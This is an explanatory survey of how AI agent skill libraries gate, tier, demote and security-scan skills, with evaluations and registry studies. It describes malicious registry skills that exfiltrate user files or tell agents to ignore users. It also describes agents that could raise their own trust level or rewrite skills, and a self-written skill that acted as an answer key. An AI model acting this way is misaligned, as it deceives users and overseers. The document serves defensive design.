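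The EnterpriseOps-Gym figures offer some indirect evidence about skills based on one attempt. The stronger model solved 330 tasks there, with one run each, and Zep produced 275 skills. If each run supported only one skill, at least 220 of the 275 came from a single run. So the gains on that benchmark probably came largely from provisional skills, and waiting for corroboration would have lost much of the benefit. The main risk with such a skill is that it works only on its original task, so repeating that task is the easiest test it can face.

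Skills also caused failures. In each EnterpriseOps-Gym comparison, they moved 14 to 32 tasks from mostly passing to mostly failing, and 73 to 94 from mostly failing to mostly passing. One cause appears in an AppWorld case where two versions of a task needed opposite rules, one selecting items that were "liked and downloaded" and the other items that were "liked or downloaded". The compiler merged the two into one skill and kept only one rule, so the skill was wrong for the other version. Successful runs supported both rules, and independent verification of each run did not prevent the bad merger. A merger can also raise a skill's tier, because the combined skill has more attempts behind it.

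All six authors work for Zep, which sells the service. In *Zep Compiles Agent Runs Into Skills* (2026), the directory APIs.io noted that Zep had also chosen the benchmarks and advised treating Zep's "up to" figures as best cases. APIs.io still approved of requiring outside confirmation before a run can support a skill.

SkillForge includes a comparison closer to the one needed. It gives a rival system the same number of skill rewrites, between 55 and 88 depending on the environment, but no trial admission and no retirement for poor performance. This design still doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of gate from each other, or from the effect of a smaller library, because the ungated system keeps every skill it receives.

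### MemClaw's six gates and inbox

MemClaw looks for repetition across agents where Zep looks for one verified success. Agents save short notes about what they did, and a scheduled process called Forge groups related sessions. When a group is large enough, a model writes a skill from it. Under the rules in MemClaw's *Lifecycle & governance*, an undated manual page, this skill has "candidate" status, and the server delivers only active skills, so agents can't see it. It must then pass six automatic gates:

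| Gate | Default requirement |
| - | - |
| Volume | The group contains at least three sessions |
| Diversity | At least three different agents contributed |
| Freshness | The group's period ends within the last 14 days |
| Poison | The same pattern isn't in a waiting period after a rejection |
| Scan | MemClaw's security scanner, Sentinel, reports the skill as clean |
| Hash binding | For an update, the live skill hasn't changed since the draft |

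A candidate fails a gate if information for that gate is missing. A candidate that passes all six gates becomes "staged" and appears in the Skills Inbox, where an administrator can approve, edit, defer, reject or quarantine it. Approval triggers another scan before the skill becomes active.

An agent can also write a skill directly. The skill starts as staged, so it skips the volume and diversity tests but still needs a clean enough scan and an administrator's approval. Administrators can publish their own skills as active without using the inbox, much as reviewers can in Claude's library. A customer can also let Forge's candidates skip the inbox if they pass every gate. Both this setting and the whole system of gates are off by default. Until a customer turns the gates on, MemClaw shows agents every stored skill.

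MemClaw's *How a Skill Is Born* (2026) describes an example in which three agents recorded six notes about releases in one European region. They noted that database migrations had to run in a certain order, and that the health check wrongly reported a fault for about 90 seconds after the switch to the new version. Forge combined the notes into a skill that told agents to use that order and wait before rolling back. The skill passed the checks and stayed hidden from agents until someone approved it.

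The diversity gate protects against one agent's fluke, since three reports from the same agent would have failed it, but it can't guarantee that the reports are independent. One of the six notes describes an error that happened to "a teammate", which another agent may have already recorded. Agents also write the notes themselves, and MemClaw doesn't describe a check like Zep's on the outcomes.

If the test server is down for a week and three agents release without tests, the evidence for changing the billing skill would meet all three of MemClaw's criteria for repetition: enough sessions, enough agents and recent evidence. The lesson "skip the integration tests" could then reach the inbox with three apparent confirmations, although all three agents were reacting to the same broken server. An administrator might find that more persuasive than one engineer's draft.

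Zep would accept a useful lesson much earlier, because it can compile a skill after one verified release. MemClaw's Forge has to wait for two more agents, so a company with only one or two agents will never reach the default number. But MemClaw's administrators see fewer candidates from isolated incidents. MemClaw has no probationary status after approval, so the evidence and the reviewer have to be right before the skill goes live.

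Caura.ai also tested Sentinel with six faulty skills and reported that it blocked all six, but according to the detailed results it stopped only five. It quarantined two that contained malicious instructions or commands, and refused one with an unsafe file path and two that were too long. Sentinel flagged the sixth, which contained a social security number and an email address, but let it continue to the inbox. If the administrator misses the warning, that data will reach every agent that can load the skill. Six examples chosen by the maker are also weak evidence of how the scanner would handle attacks it wasn't built for.

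### Demotion and recovery in OpenClaw Hybrid Memory

OpenClaw Hybrid Memory is a memory plugin for OpenClaw with its own process for writing skills. According to its manual page *Skill Pipelines*, which covers version 2026.5.190 and later, a newly installed skill starts as "experimental" and becomes "trusted" after three uses without a correction. The plugin demotes a skill if too many of its uses count as false positives, which apparently means that the skill activated wrongly. It also archives skills that nobody uses.

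Three clean uses give a trust value of only 0.44 under Zep's formula, which would normally require far more evidence. A use can also count as clean simply because nobody corrected the agent. If three billing releases go out without tests and no one notices, the skill becomes trusted for behavior that a reviewer should question. By default, a person must still approve moving a skill out of the folder for automatically generated skills if it came from an extracted procedure.

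Demotion suits faults that users see repeatedly, such as a billing skill that keeps opening when someone asks to release the website. It is less useful for rare but serious failures, because the plugin can count a failure only after it happens. Operators can check for faults visible in a skill's text by running `skills rescan`, which applies the current validation rules to installed skills and quarantines those that fail. This can catch skills that were admitted under older rules or whose files have since changed.

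Automatic demotion can also affect a good skill. Suppose the billing skill kept activating on website releases because of a badly written agent prompt. The team corrects the prompt, but the old errors still count against the skill. An operator can inspect its record and run `skills reset` with a reason. The skill returns to experimental status, and the plugin counts only uses after the reset, so the earlier errors can't demote it again.

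The plugin also restores a demoted skill automatically after five clean uses, so agents can evidently still use a skill after its demotion. Automatic restoration helps when the cause of the demotion has disappeared and no operator is watching. It can also bring back a skill that still misfires occasionally, especially if the five clean uses don't have to be consecutive (the manual page is unclear on this). An operator can permanently reject a skill they consider beyond repair.

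## Research proposals for trust tiers

Zep's tiers mainly affect how easily agents find a skill. In three research designs from 2026, a skill's tier determines what the agent may do with it. Only one of the designs includes experiments, which test its audit check rather than whether its tiers prevent harm.

To compare the designs, suppose a shop's support agent has written a skill that looks up an order, checks it against the returns policy and refunds the customer. Most refunds are small, but the agent may issue hundreds of them, and the shop can't easily recover money paid out by mistake.

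### Four tiers of access

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 65 papers on agent skills, propose these tiers:

1. Metadata only: the agent sees the skill's name and description.
2. Instruction access: the agent can also read the instructions.
3. Supervised execution: the agent can act on the skill, but each action needs the user's approval or runs in a restricted sandbox.
4. Autonomous execution: the agent acts without separate approvals, within limits set in advance and under monitoring.

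Jiang and colleagues propose that an untrusted skill start with metadata only and be promoted by explicit decision, backed by a check of where it came from. After several reliable supervised runs, the skill may become autonomous, and a single safety violation should demote it. They don't specify how many runs a skill needs, what counts as a violation or how far a demoted skill falls.

Instruction access is harder to build than it looks, because an agent that reads "refund the customer" and has a payment tool may use the tool. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this tier isolates a skill only if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, requires separate approval for tool use while the agent reads. The origin check also does little for an agent-written skill, because it can confirm that the shop's own agent wrote the refund procedure but not that the procedure is right.

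The survey offers the tiers as a proposal and reports no test of them.

### Verification before use

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) bases a skill's level on checks that people or test programs complete before the agent starts work. Successful use, such as a thousand correct refunds, would not raise it.

| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions that need approval |
| - | - | - |
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill's behavior | All |
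| Declared | An authorized signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within its manifest | Those outside the manifest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed test runs with agents that try to do damage | Those outside the manifest |
| Formal | A program has produced a proof that a computer can check | Those outside the manifest |

The manifest is a signed list of what the skill may do, such as paying refunds or reading certain files. A skill with only a signature is still unverified, because the signature identifies the signer but doesn't show how the skill behaves. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration.

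An action is irreversible if the runtime can't restore the earlier state by itself. Payments and emails are irreversible, but the runtime can buffer some file changes and discard them. Looking up an order therefore never requires approval, while paying a refund under an unverified skill always does. An operator can let a fixed policy or a remote service make the approval decision instead of a person. Metere is inconsistent about actions outside a verified skill's manifest, which require approval in one passage and are refused in another.

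A signer who declares the refund skill vouches only for the kinds of action it takes. If the skill refunds customers who never returned the goods, it still stays within its manifest, and the agent can make those payments without asking anyone.

### A two-way check of the log

To reach the "tested" level, a skill must satisfy a criterion that compares the runtime's log with the world. Every change in the world must match an action that the log records as approved and executed, and every such record must match a change. Metere takes a fixed set of objects, records their state before the run (s₀) and after it (s₁), and compares the difference with the log L:

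```
D = delta(s₀, s₁)
S = { r ∈ L | r.type = irreversible.executed, r.ok = true }
Pass if and only if D = S, comparing operation and target only
```

Repeated actions count separately. If the agent pays a customer without logging it, D contains a payment that S lacks. If the log reports a refund that the payment system never made, S contains an entry that D lacks. The check also fails if someone approves a refund for one customer and the money goes to another. But the comparison ignores amounts, so a $400 refund passes even if the customer was owed $40.

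In a closed test environment, a practical check can meet this criterion. Metere ran 27,000 simulations with 10 to 200 files and two to eight agents in roles such as "cleaner" and "consolidator". The test program left 5,400 runs fault-free and inserted one fault into each of the others, such as an unlogged change or a false log entry. The check classified every run correctly. This was expected because the faults were exactly those that the criterion rules out and the program could compare complete copies of the files.

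In the runs without faults, the runtime approved every irreversible file change the agents requested, and the check passed them all because the log was accurate. The criterion therefore tests whether the runtime keeps accurate records and carries out what it approved, not whether the approved actions were sensible.

Metere also had ten families of language models produce 9,724 harmful and harmless requests involving Discord and Telegram. Enclawed, the open-source runtime made by Metere's company, blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Adding a behavioral monitor raised these figures to 80.2% and 0.6%. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real fault. The experiment tested the runtime's security and did not measure whether skills at higher levels behave better.

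A live payment system is harder to check than a folder of files, because colleagues issue refunds while the agent is working. The shop could give the agent its own payment credentials and compare the log each evening with the provider's list of refunds made under them. This would be worth doing, although it would miss a refund that a bank rejects three days later, or a leak of a customer's details that changes nothing in the system. Passing the check on any number of completed runs also doesn't guarantee that the next one will pass.

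### From shadow to full autonomy

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, describe a company whose staff and agents work from one shared collection of text files. Each skill's file states its level on a "trust gradient":

- Shadow: the agent drafts actions but never carries them out.
- Assist: a person approves each draft before the agent acts.
- Autonomous-sampled: the agent acts alone, and a person spot-checks a fraction of its actions.
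- Full: the agent acts freely, subject to audits afterwards.

Trust levels apply to individual skills, not to the agent as a whole. For example, a sales agent may assess potential customers with full autonomy but only draft contract negotiations. Some sensitive actions, including refunds above a threshold, need approval whatever level the skill has reached. The sampled stage lets a company reduce supervision gradually, whereas the supervised tier in *SoK* leads straight to autonomy.

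A person must authorize every increase in a skill's level. A program with fixed rules may lower the level after a severe decline in the skill's results, but Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how outcomes should otherwise change it, so a manager who has seen 40 good refunds has no guidance on whether that is enough to promote the skill. They would judge a pilot mainly by how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, checked against how often it gets worse or has to be rolled back. If managers treat that time as a target, they may promote skills too early.

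The trust gradient is untested. Larsen and Moghaddam call their work a position paper, and their proposed experiment would compare ways of storing a company's knowledge, not ways of granting trust.

### Who may change the level

All three designs prevent agents from setting their own trust level. Otherwise, an agent that had read a planted instruction or overestimated its own work could write "full" into the refund skill and start issuing refunds. In Jiang and colleagues' design, the runtime controls tier changes and ignores any request in the skill's text. Metere's runtime fixes the level before a session begins. Larsen and Moghaddam block agents from editing the trust field and use ordinary program code to check the level in a verified copy of the file each time an agent acts.

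Protecting a skill's trust fields isn't enough if an agent can rewrite the instructions below them. Larsen and Moghaddam allow automatic revisions to a skill's text and exempt only the trust fields. A refund skill with full autonomy could apparently gain the line "refund without waiting for the return" and keep that autonomy. Metere prevents this by treating any attempt to modify a loaded skill as an irreversible action. If someone approves the change, the result is a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

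Agents can also influence their level indirectly if managers promote a skill based on the agent's own reports. Zep's requirement of independent verification would help prevent this.

### Approvals over the first 50 refunds

Suppose each use of the skill issues one refund, every tenth refund is over $100 and always needs approval, and nothing goes wrong. Suppose also that a skill can move up after 20 uses at its current level. The threshold of 20 is arbitrary, since neither *SoK* nor the trust gradient gives a number.

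| Design and starting point | Approvals before payment | Other work by people |
| - | - | - |
| Four tiers, from supervised execution | 23 | Deciding to admit and promote the skill |
| Verification levels, skill left unverified | 50 | None |
| Verification levels, skill verified before its first use | 5 | Reviewing the skill, and testing it for the "tested" level |
| Trust gradient, from shadow | 21 | Paying 20 refunds by hand, two promotions and a few spot checks |

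The four-tier design needs approval for the first 20 refunds and then for the three large ones among the remaining 30. Under the trust gradient, staff pay the first 20 refunds themselves and approve the next 20. The last ten include one large refund. A verified skill needs the fewest approvals because someone examined it in advance.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as an action. Suppose each use consists of looking up the order, paying the customer and sending a confirmation email. Jiang and colleagues require approval for every supervised action, which makes 60 approvals in the first 20 uses. Metere exempts the lookup but counts the email, so the unverified skill needs 100 approvals over 50 uses. A product could avoid many of these approvals by asking for one per refund instead of one per action.

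### When early successes are easy

Twenty good refunds may all be of the same simple kind. If one refund in twenty involves an order partly paid with a gift card, there is a 36% chance that none of the first twenty does (0.95²⁰). The skill would then become autonomous before anyone had seen how it handles such an order.

Successful drafts are also weak evidence that an agent can carry out the action itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates evidence that an agent analyzes well from evidence that it can act alone, and treats sandbox results as evidence only about the sandbox. In shadow mode, the refund agent can show that it calculates the right amount, but it never encounters a payment system that times out after paying the customer. In that case, it might pay the customer again.

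The same paper lists stress tests, unfamiliar cases and gradually rising value limits as possible conditions for promotion. The shop could test the agent on a few prepared gift-card orders and a simulated timeout, and limit it to $20 refunds at first. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents autonomy separately for each class of task, based on their results on a prepared test set. Under this approach, the shop's agent could refund card payments alone while a person still approved gift-card refunds.

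An average score can hide a problem with new cases. In a small pilot for *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) tested an agent that imitates a professional's way of working. When requests moved to new topics, its mean quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear, realistic next step was only 0.770. The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model assigned the scores on a few dozen requests and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

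### Demotion after one violation

Under the rule in *SoK*, a skill that causes a violation in 1% of uses has about a 40% chance of demotion within 50 autonomous uses. A skill that causes a violation in 0.1% of uses has a 63% chance within 1,000. A frequently used skill is therefore more likely to be demoted than an equally safe one that agents rarely use. In the refund example, one violation at the 25th use would send the skill back for another 20 supervised uses and raise the total number of approvals from 23 to 41.

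This is reasonable for serious violations. If the agent has paid a stranger, 18 extra approvals are a small burden, and the shop should find out what happened before it lets the agent pay anyone else unsupervised. It makes less sense if the "violation" was a monitor's false alarm. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, calls for immediate demotion after a critical error, but demotion for ordinary errors only if their rate stays above a limit for two consecutive work cycles. Weber and Taneja similarly demote a skill when people have to correct too large a share of its outputs.

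A rule can also demote skills too slowly. *Skill-as-API* (2026) proposes lowering another agent's trust tier after three consecutive failures. If the shop applied that rule to a refund skill that failed 20% of the time, independently on each use, the skill would have only about a 27% chance of being demoted within 50 uses.

A rule that cuts an agent's authority only after a sudden drop in trust can miss a gradual decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that raises authority slowly and cuts it as soon as a score for trust, stability and risk drops sharply. The simulation used 100 artificial histories and no real agent. When conditions worsened suddenly, the agent had more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 time steps in the bad period. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the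 average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9 steps, because the rule reacts to a sudden drop and not to a low score. A rule that waited for three poor readings before lowering authority left it too high for about ten steps, whether the decline was sudden or gradual.

A rule triggered only by a violation could miss a skill's gradual decline. If a shop tightens its returns policy several times, an outdated refund skill may become increasingly overgenerous without any single payment setting off an alarm. Spot checks would be more likely to reveal this.

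### Approving each action or reviewing the skill

Metere argues that requiring approval for every irreversible action is unsustainable because busy people start approving everything. Two papers provide some evidence for this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 study participants used "Always Allow" only to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved automatic approval.

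*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People asked to approve or block every action spent 142 seconds on average and blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the excessive ones, so fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. However, the session may have been too short to produce much fatigue, and nobody's real money was at stake.

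Deciding in advance did not improve protection either. A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. These rules covered broad types of action, so the result is only weak evidence about an expert's review of one skill.

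Careless approvals also weaken the evidence for promotion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Twenty approved refunds could mean that the skill works or that nobody checked them. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring reviewers' attention with occasional planted checks. The shop could insert an obviously wrong refund, with payment blocked, and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

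Whether reviewing a skill takes less time than approving its actions individually depends on how carefully people check each action. At the speed in Yan's experiment, about eight seconds per action, 50 approvals take less than seven minutes, and a 30-minute review of the skill would take as long as about 228 approvals. If an approver instead spends two minutes opening the order and checking the return, the review takes as long as checking 15 refunds and saves time after that, provided it makes those checks unnecessary. A shop that issues 200 refunds a day would reach that point within hours, while one that issues a refund each month would need more than a year.

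## Experiments on admitting skills by evidence

A half-hour review of a skill is worth the time only if it leads to better work. Three claims are easy to confuse: that people write better skills than agents do, that reviewed skills work better than unreviewed ones, and that the review caused the difference. Comparing human and machine authors tests only which of them writes better skills. Approved skills may work better than unapproved ones simply because careful authors submit more of them. To measure the effect of review, researchers have to compare agents' results with and without the approval gate, using the same pool of candidate skills.

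### Curated and self-written skills in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks, such as finding flood risks in river data or analyzing hedge funds' filings. Each combination attempted every task three times with curated skills and three times without. A fixed program checked the results. The instructions never named the skills, so agents had to find them, and the benchmark's reviewers rejected skills that gave away a task's answer.

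The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both older than the Opus 5.5 that Zep used. On the flood task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% because the skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses, while agents without the skill improvised. Software engineering tasks gained less, 11.6 points on average, probably because models already know more about that work.

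Results were worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 attempts, which could be due to chance. But when Li and colleagues read the transcripts, they found plausible causes, such as a skill that prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

They also used three of the combinations to test skills that agents wrote for themselves. An agent read the task and wrote one or more skills with Anthropic's skill-creator. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

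| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Jiang and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the benchmark, agents with self-written skills scored an average of only 1.3 points lower than agents without skills, across seven combinations. Li and colleagues changed the models and tasks between versions, so the larger deficit in the later version doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

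The agents worked under an unusual handicap, which weakens the table's apparent evidence that people write better skills than agents. Li and colleagues told them not to solve the task first, so they had no experience to record, whereas OpenClaw, Hermes and Zep write skills after an agent has done the work. The curated skills may not all have human authors either, because Li and colleagues describe screening the task instructions for machine-written text, but not the skills.

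Their audit of the self-written skills found several different problems:

- In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the skills, so their contents can't explain the results.
- In a Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt before the agent had delivered the file the task asked for.
- A skill for measuring a 3D scan told agents to treat the coordinates as millimetres, and their answers were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous.
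- The clearest success was a skill for repairing a web page. It listed the faulty components and the page elements that the checker would inspect, so it was effectively an answer key.

The web page skill matters most for the design of gates because it would perfectly pass a gate that tested each candidate only on the task it came from, then be useless on the next web page. A gate therefore needs held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in writing the skill.

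SkillsBench cannot show whether reviewed skills are better than unreviewed ones, because nobody ran its tasks with low-rated skills. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality ratings. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. The team also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gain of 16.6 points is therefore what good skills add on tasks where skills help.

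Even a good skill can lose much of its value in a large library. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Agents first had to load all the curated skills, then chose which to load, and later had to retrieve them from a collection of about 34,000. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions, although the curated skills were available in all of them.

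### Assigning credit before admission

SkillsVote has a gate for skills that agents write from experience. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, describe a process in which a model examines each finished run before anything enters the library:

1. It divides the run into subtasks, each with one goal, one main kind of evidence about the outcome, and at most one skill.
2. It records whether that evidence is feedback from the environment, such as a test result, or a person's judgement, or whether there is none.
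3. It decides what caused the outcome: the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the evaluation itself.
4. It extracts any discovery that would be useful again, and discards details specific to the task.
5. If the subtask succeeded and the discovery is reusable, the discovery can enter the library. SkillsVote groups matching discoveries, then edits an existing skill, creates a new one or, if the evidence is weak, does nothing.

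In the billing example, SkillsVote should attribute the timeouts to the environment and leave the integration tests in the skill. Like OpenClaw's background review, it relies on the model to identify the cause.

Liu and colleagues started with an empty library and let SkillsVote update it as agents worked through two sets of programming tasks. They compared SkillsVote with a simpler system, in which a single prompt told the agent to use skill-creator after each run. The simpler system had no separate step for assigning credit.

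| Benchmark and model | No skills | skill-creator after each run | SkillsVote |
| - | - | - | - |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 55.8% | 59.6% |

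SkillsVote scored higher than using no skills in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, while the simpler system scored lower than using no skills in three. SkillsVote beat the simpler system by about two points on average, which is some evidence that selective admission helps when agents write all the skills.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. SkillsVote differs from the simpler system in how it assigns credit, admits discoveries, groups them and edits skills, and any of these could account for the difference in results. The main experiments don't include a version of SkillsVote with only the admission rule removed. The individual results are also uncertain because agents attempted each of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks only once. The advantage of 0.3 points with GPT-5.4 mini represents about two tasks, and the advantage of 3.8 points with GPT-5.5 about 28.

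The gate also did not keep out everything harmful. With GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, SkillsVote raised the overall success rate by 2.6 points and the rate on medium tasks from 54.9% to 62.9%, but the rate on hard tasks fell from 40.7% to 34.0%.

The largest gains came from a library that SkillsVote built beforehand from 48 tasks in a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. With this fixed library, GPT-5.2 gained 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini gained 5.8 and GPT-5.5 gained 1.4. During construction, the model that assigned credit could consult the correct answers, which a company usually doesn't have for its own work. Liu and colleagues kept those answers out of the skills. Access to the answers may have produced a better library by improving the evidence, but agents also had the whole library from the first task, unlike in the other experiment.

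### Screening for quality and choosing for the task

Liu and colleagues also tried a library that had passed only a general quality review. They collected more than 1.68 million public skills and profiled them for software requirements, quality and verifiability. Most of the skills they rated were consistent, but far fewer gave a way to verify success. They then removed faulty files and duplicates, filtered for quality, and kept about 10,000 skills from GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars.

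Agents using this library did better than agents without skills in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. The largest gain was 4.0 points, for GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench, and the largest loss was 3.4, for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro. A skill can therefore pass a sensible general review and still hurt performance on a particular task. The experiment didn't test the skills that failed the screening, and those might have done even worse.

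The best causal evidence in *SkillsVote* concerns which admitted skills an agent sees for a given task, a decision made after admission. Normally, a separate agent first searches the library and picks a small set of relevant skills. Liu and colleagues ran the hard Terminal-Bench tasks with and without this selection, and measured the average gains and losses compared with having no skills.

| Library | Agent sees the library directly | Agent sees a selection |
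| - | - | - |
| Built during the test | +3.3 and −6.7 points | +6.0 and −6.0 points |
| Built beforehand | +11.3 and −3.3 points | +15.3 and −2.0 points |

The selection improved the net result by about 3 points with the first library and 5 with the second. Limiting each agent to relevant skills may therefore help a company with a large library as much as stricter admission would.

### Repairing, merging and retiring skills

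Some defects appear only after a library has grown. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that maintains skills after admission. It stores each skill with its preconditions, expected output, known failures and a way to check the output. It then uses simple rules to merge duplicates, restore missing files, retire skills that are rarely useful, and add missing checks or converters between skills whose formats don't match.

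Song and colleagues applied this maintenance to a library of 200 skills and gave the maintained library to seven agents, which planned household chores in ALFWorld, the game that Zep also used. The largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, or about 16 extra successes in 555 attempts. SkillWeaver gained 2.5 points, and four other agents gained between 0.5 and 1.1.

Maintenance made no difference to the seventh agent, ReAct, which received the whole library as a plain list and succeeded 11.9% of the time with or without it. Song and colleagues also warn that maintenance may conflict with agents that repair skills while working. Their own success rates don't support this, because SkillWeaver repairs skills this way and had the second-largest gain.

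Song and colleagues had more success with a complete agent built around SkillOps, which completed 79.5% of the chores. Removing either library maintenance or merging lowered the rate to 71.9%, and no longer retiring skills lowered it to 73.2%. Removing repair lowered it to 55.9%, but the agent also repairs plans during a task, so this drop doesn't measure the value of repairing the library. The complete agent also had unusually detailed information about each task. When they gave a plain planning model similar details in a smaller test, it too reached 79.5%.

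These results are a weak guide to a company's skill library. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a plan counted as successful only if it exactly matched a reference sequence. The skills came from SkillsBench, whose office, finance and science procedures have little to do with the household chores in the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence about removing irrelevant skills than about improving procedures.

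The rules are also too simple to catch some of the defects in the billing example. SkillOps merges skills only if their main text is identical, so it would miss "release-billing" if that skill had nearly the same steps in different words. It retires a little-used skill only if a duplicate exists, so it would keep the library's only billing skill even if the first step paused a job queue that the company had replaced.

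### Weak checks and their errors

Any gate that relies on evidence is limited by the check that produces the evidence. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers published by the end of May, compares the main kinds:

| Check | What it detects well | What it can miss |
| - | - | - |
| Running tests | Procedures that fail in the tested cases | Failures on other kinds of task |
| A language model's judgement | Unclear or implausible instructions | Errors in a skill written to satisfy the scoring criteria |
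| Reversing a change if results get worse | Harm on the tasks it monitors | Harm on all other tasks |
| Usefulness in real work | Skills that don't help in practice | Harm done before enough evidence accumulates |

Li's survey concludes that these limits explain why more capable systems admit skills in stages, with a trial period and the option of quarantine or rollback. It also finds that admission and repair matter repeatedly across the literature, although the papers' models and tasks differ too much to compare their scores directly.

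SkillOpt and SkillGen use stronger tests than a single successful run. SkillOpt tries edits to a skill on held-out tasks before accepting them. SkillGen counts the failures that a new skill fixes and subtracts the successes it breaks, so the skill gets no credit for tasks the agent could already do.

A third system, PSN, admits a skill tentatively and reverses the change if success on recent tasks drops by more than 20%. The choice of threshold determines how often a gate makes each kind of mistake. Suppose that agents normally succeed on 80% of tasks. One new skill lowers this to 70%, and another has no effect. If the 20% means percentage points, the chances of error are as follows:

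| Rule for removing a new skill | Harmful skill stays | Harmless skill is removed |
| - | - | - |
| Success over 20 tasks drops by more than 20 points | 89% | 1% |
| Success over 20 tasks drops by more than 5 points | 42% | 20% |
| Success over 200 tasks drops by more than 5 points | 7% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the team knows the earlier success rate exactly, so rules used in practice will produce more errors. With only 20 tasks, a stricter threshold catches more harmful skills but removes many harmless ones. More tasks reduce both kinds of error under the 5-point rule. They wouldn't help the 20-point rule, because the harmful skill lowers the true success rate by only ten points. A team that releases its billing service weekly would need almost four years to complete 200 tasks.

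Teams can notice a wrongly admitted skill when it causes a failure, but they have no results to examine for one that was wrongly rejected. To measure both kinds of error, researchers would need to run accepted and rejected candidates on the same held-out tasks. Running the whole pool again without a gate would show whether admission itself improved the work. SkillForge combined its trial admission and retirement rules, so it also doesn't show whether admission itself helped.

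Scores from separate papers aren't directly comparable, even when the papers use a benchmark with the same name. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 SkillsBench tasks, but only 79 of them were in the 86-task version used to test an earlier method, SkillRevise. Some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments.

A company could collect better evidence from its own reviews. Its billing team, for example, could run every tenth rejected skill on a test server alongside a random sample of accepted ones, and have someone judge the results without knowing which skills were rejected. If the rejected skills did just as well, the reviewers would be delaying useful work for little benefit.

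## What security scans catch: evidence from public skill registries

Most of the products described so far can scan a skill before a person reads it, and some rely on the scan alone. Their makers publish little about how often the scans are wrong. Public registries, websites where people publish and find skills, offer better evidence because researchers can download tens of thousands of skills and check the scan results.

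### How researchers found 157 malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills listed on two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both sites collect skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. The researchers downloaded the listings in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or telling an agent to ignore its user. A language model helped with the instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
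2. They ran each of these skills several times in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did for up to 60 seconds. This left 762.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged that it probably or definitely was. This left 157, or about one skill in 627.

The registries later removed all 157 skills. One publisher had produced 85 of them from a single template, each imitating a different well-known brand. Another skill was a near-copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three added lines that uploaded the user's files to an outsider. Someone reading the whole file could easily miss those lines, but they would stand out in a comparison with the original.

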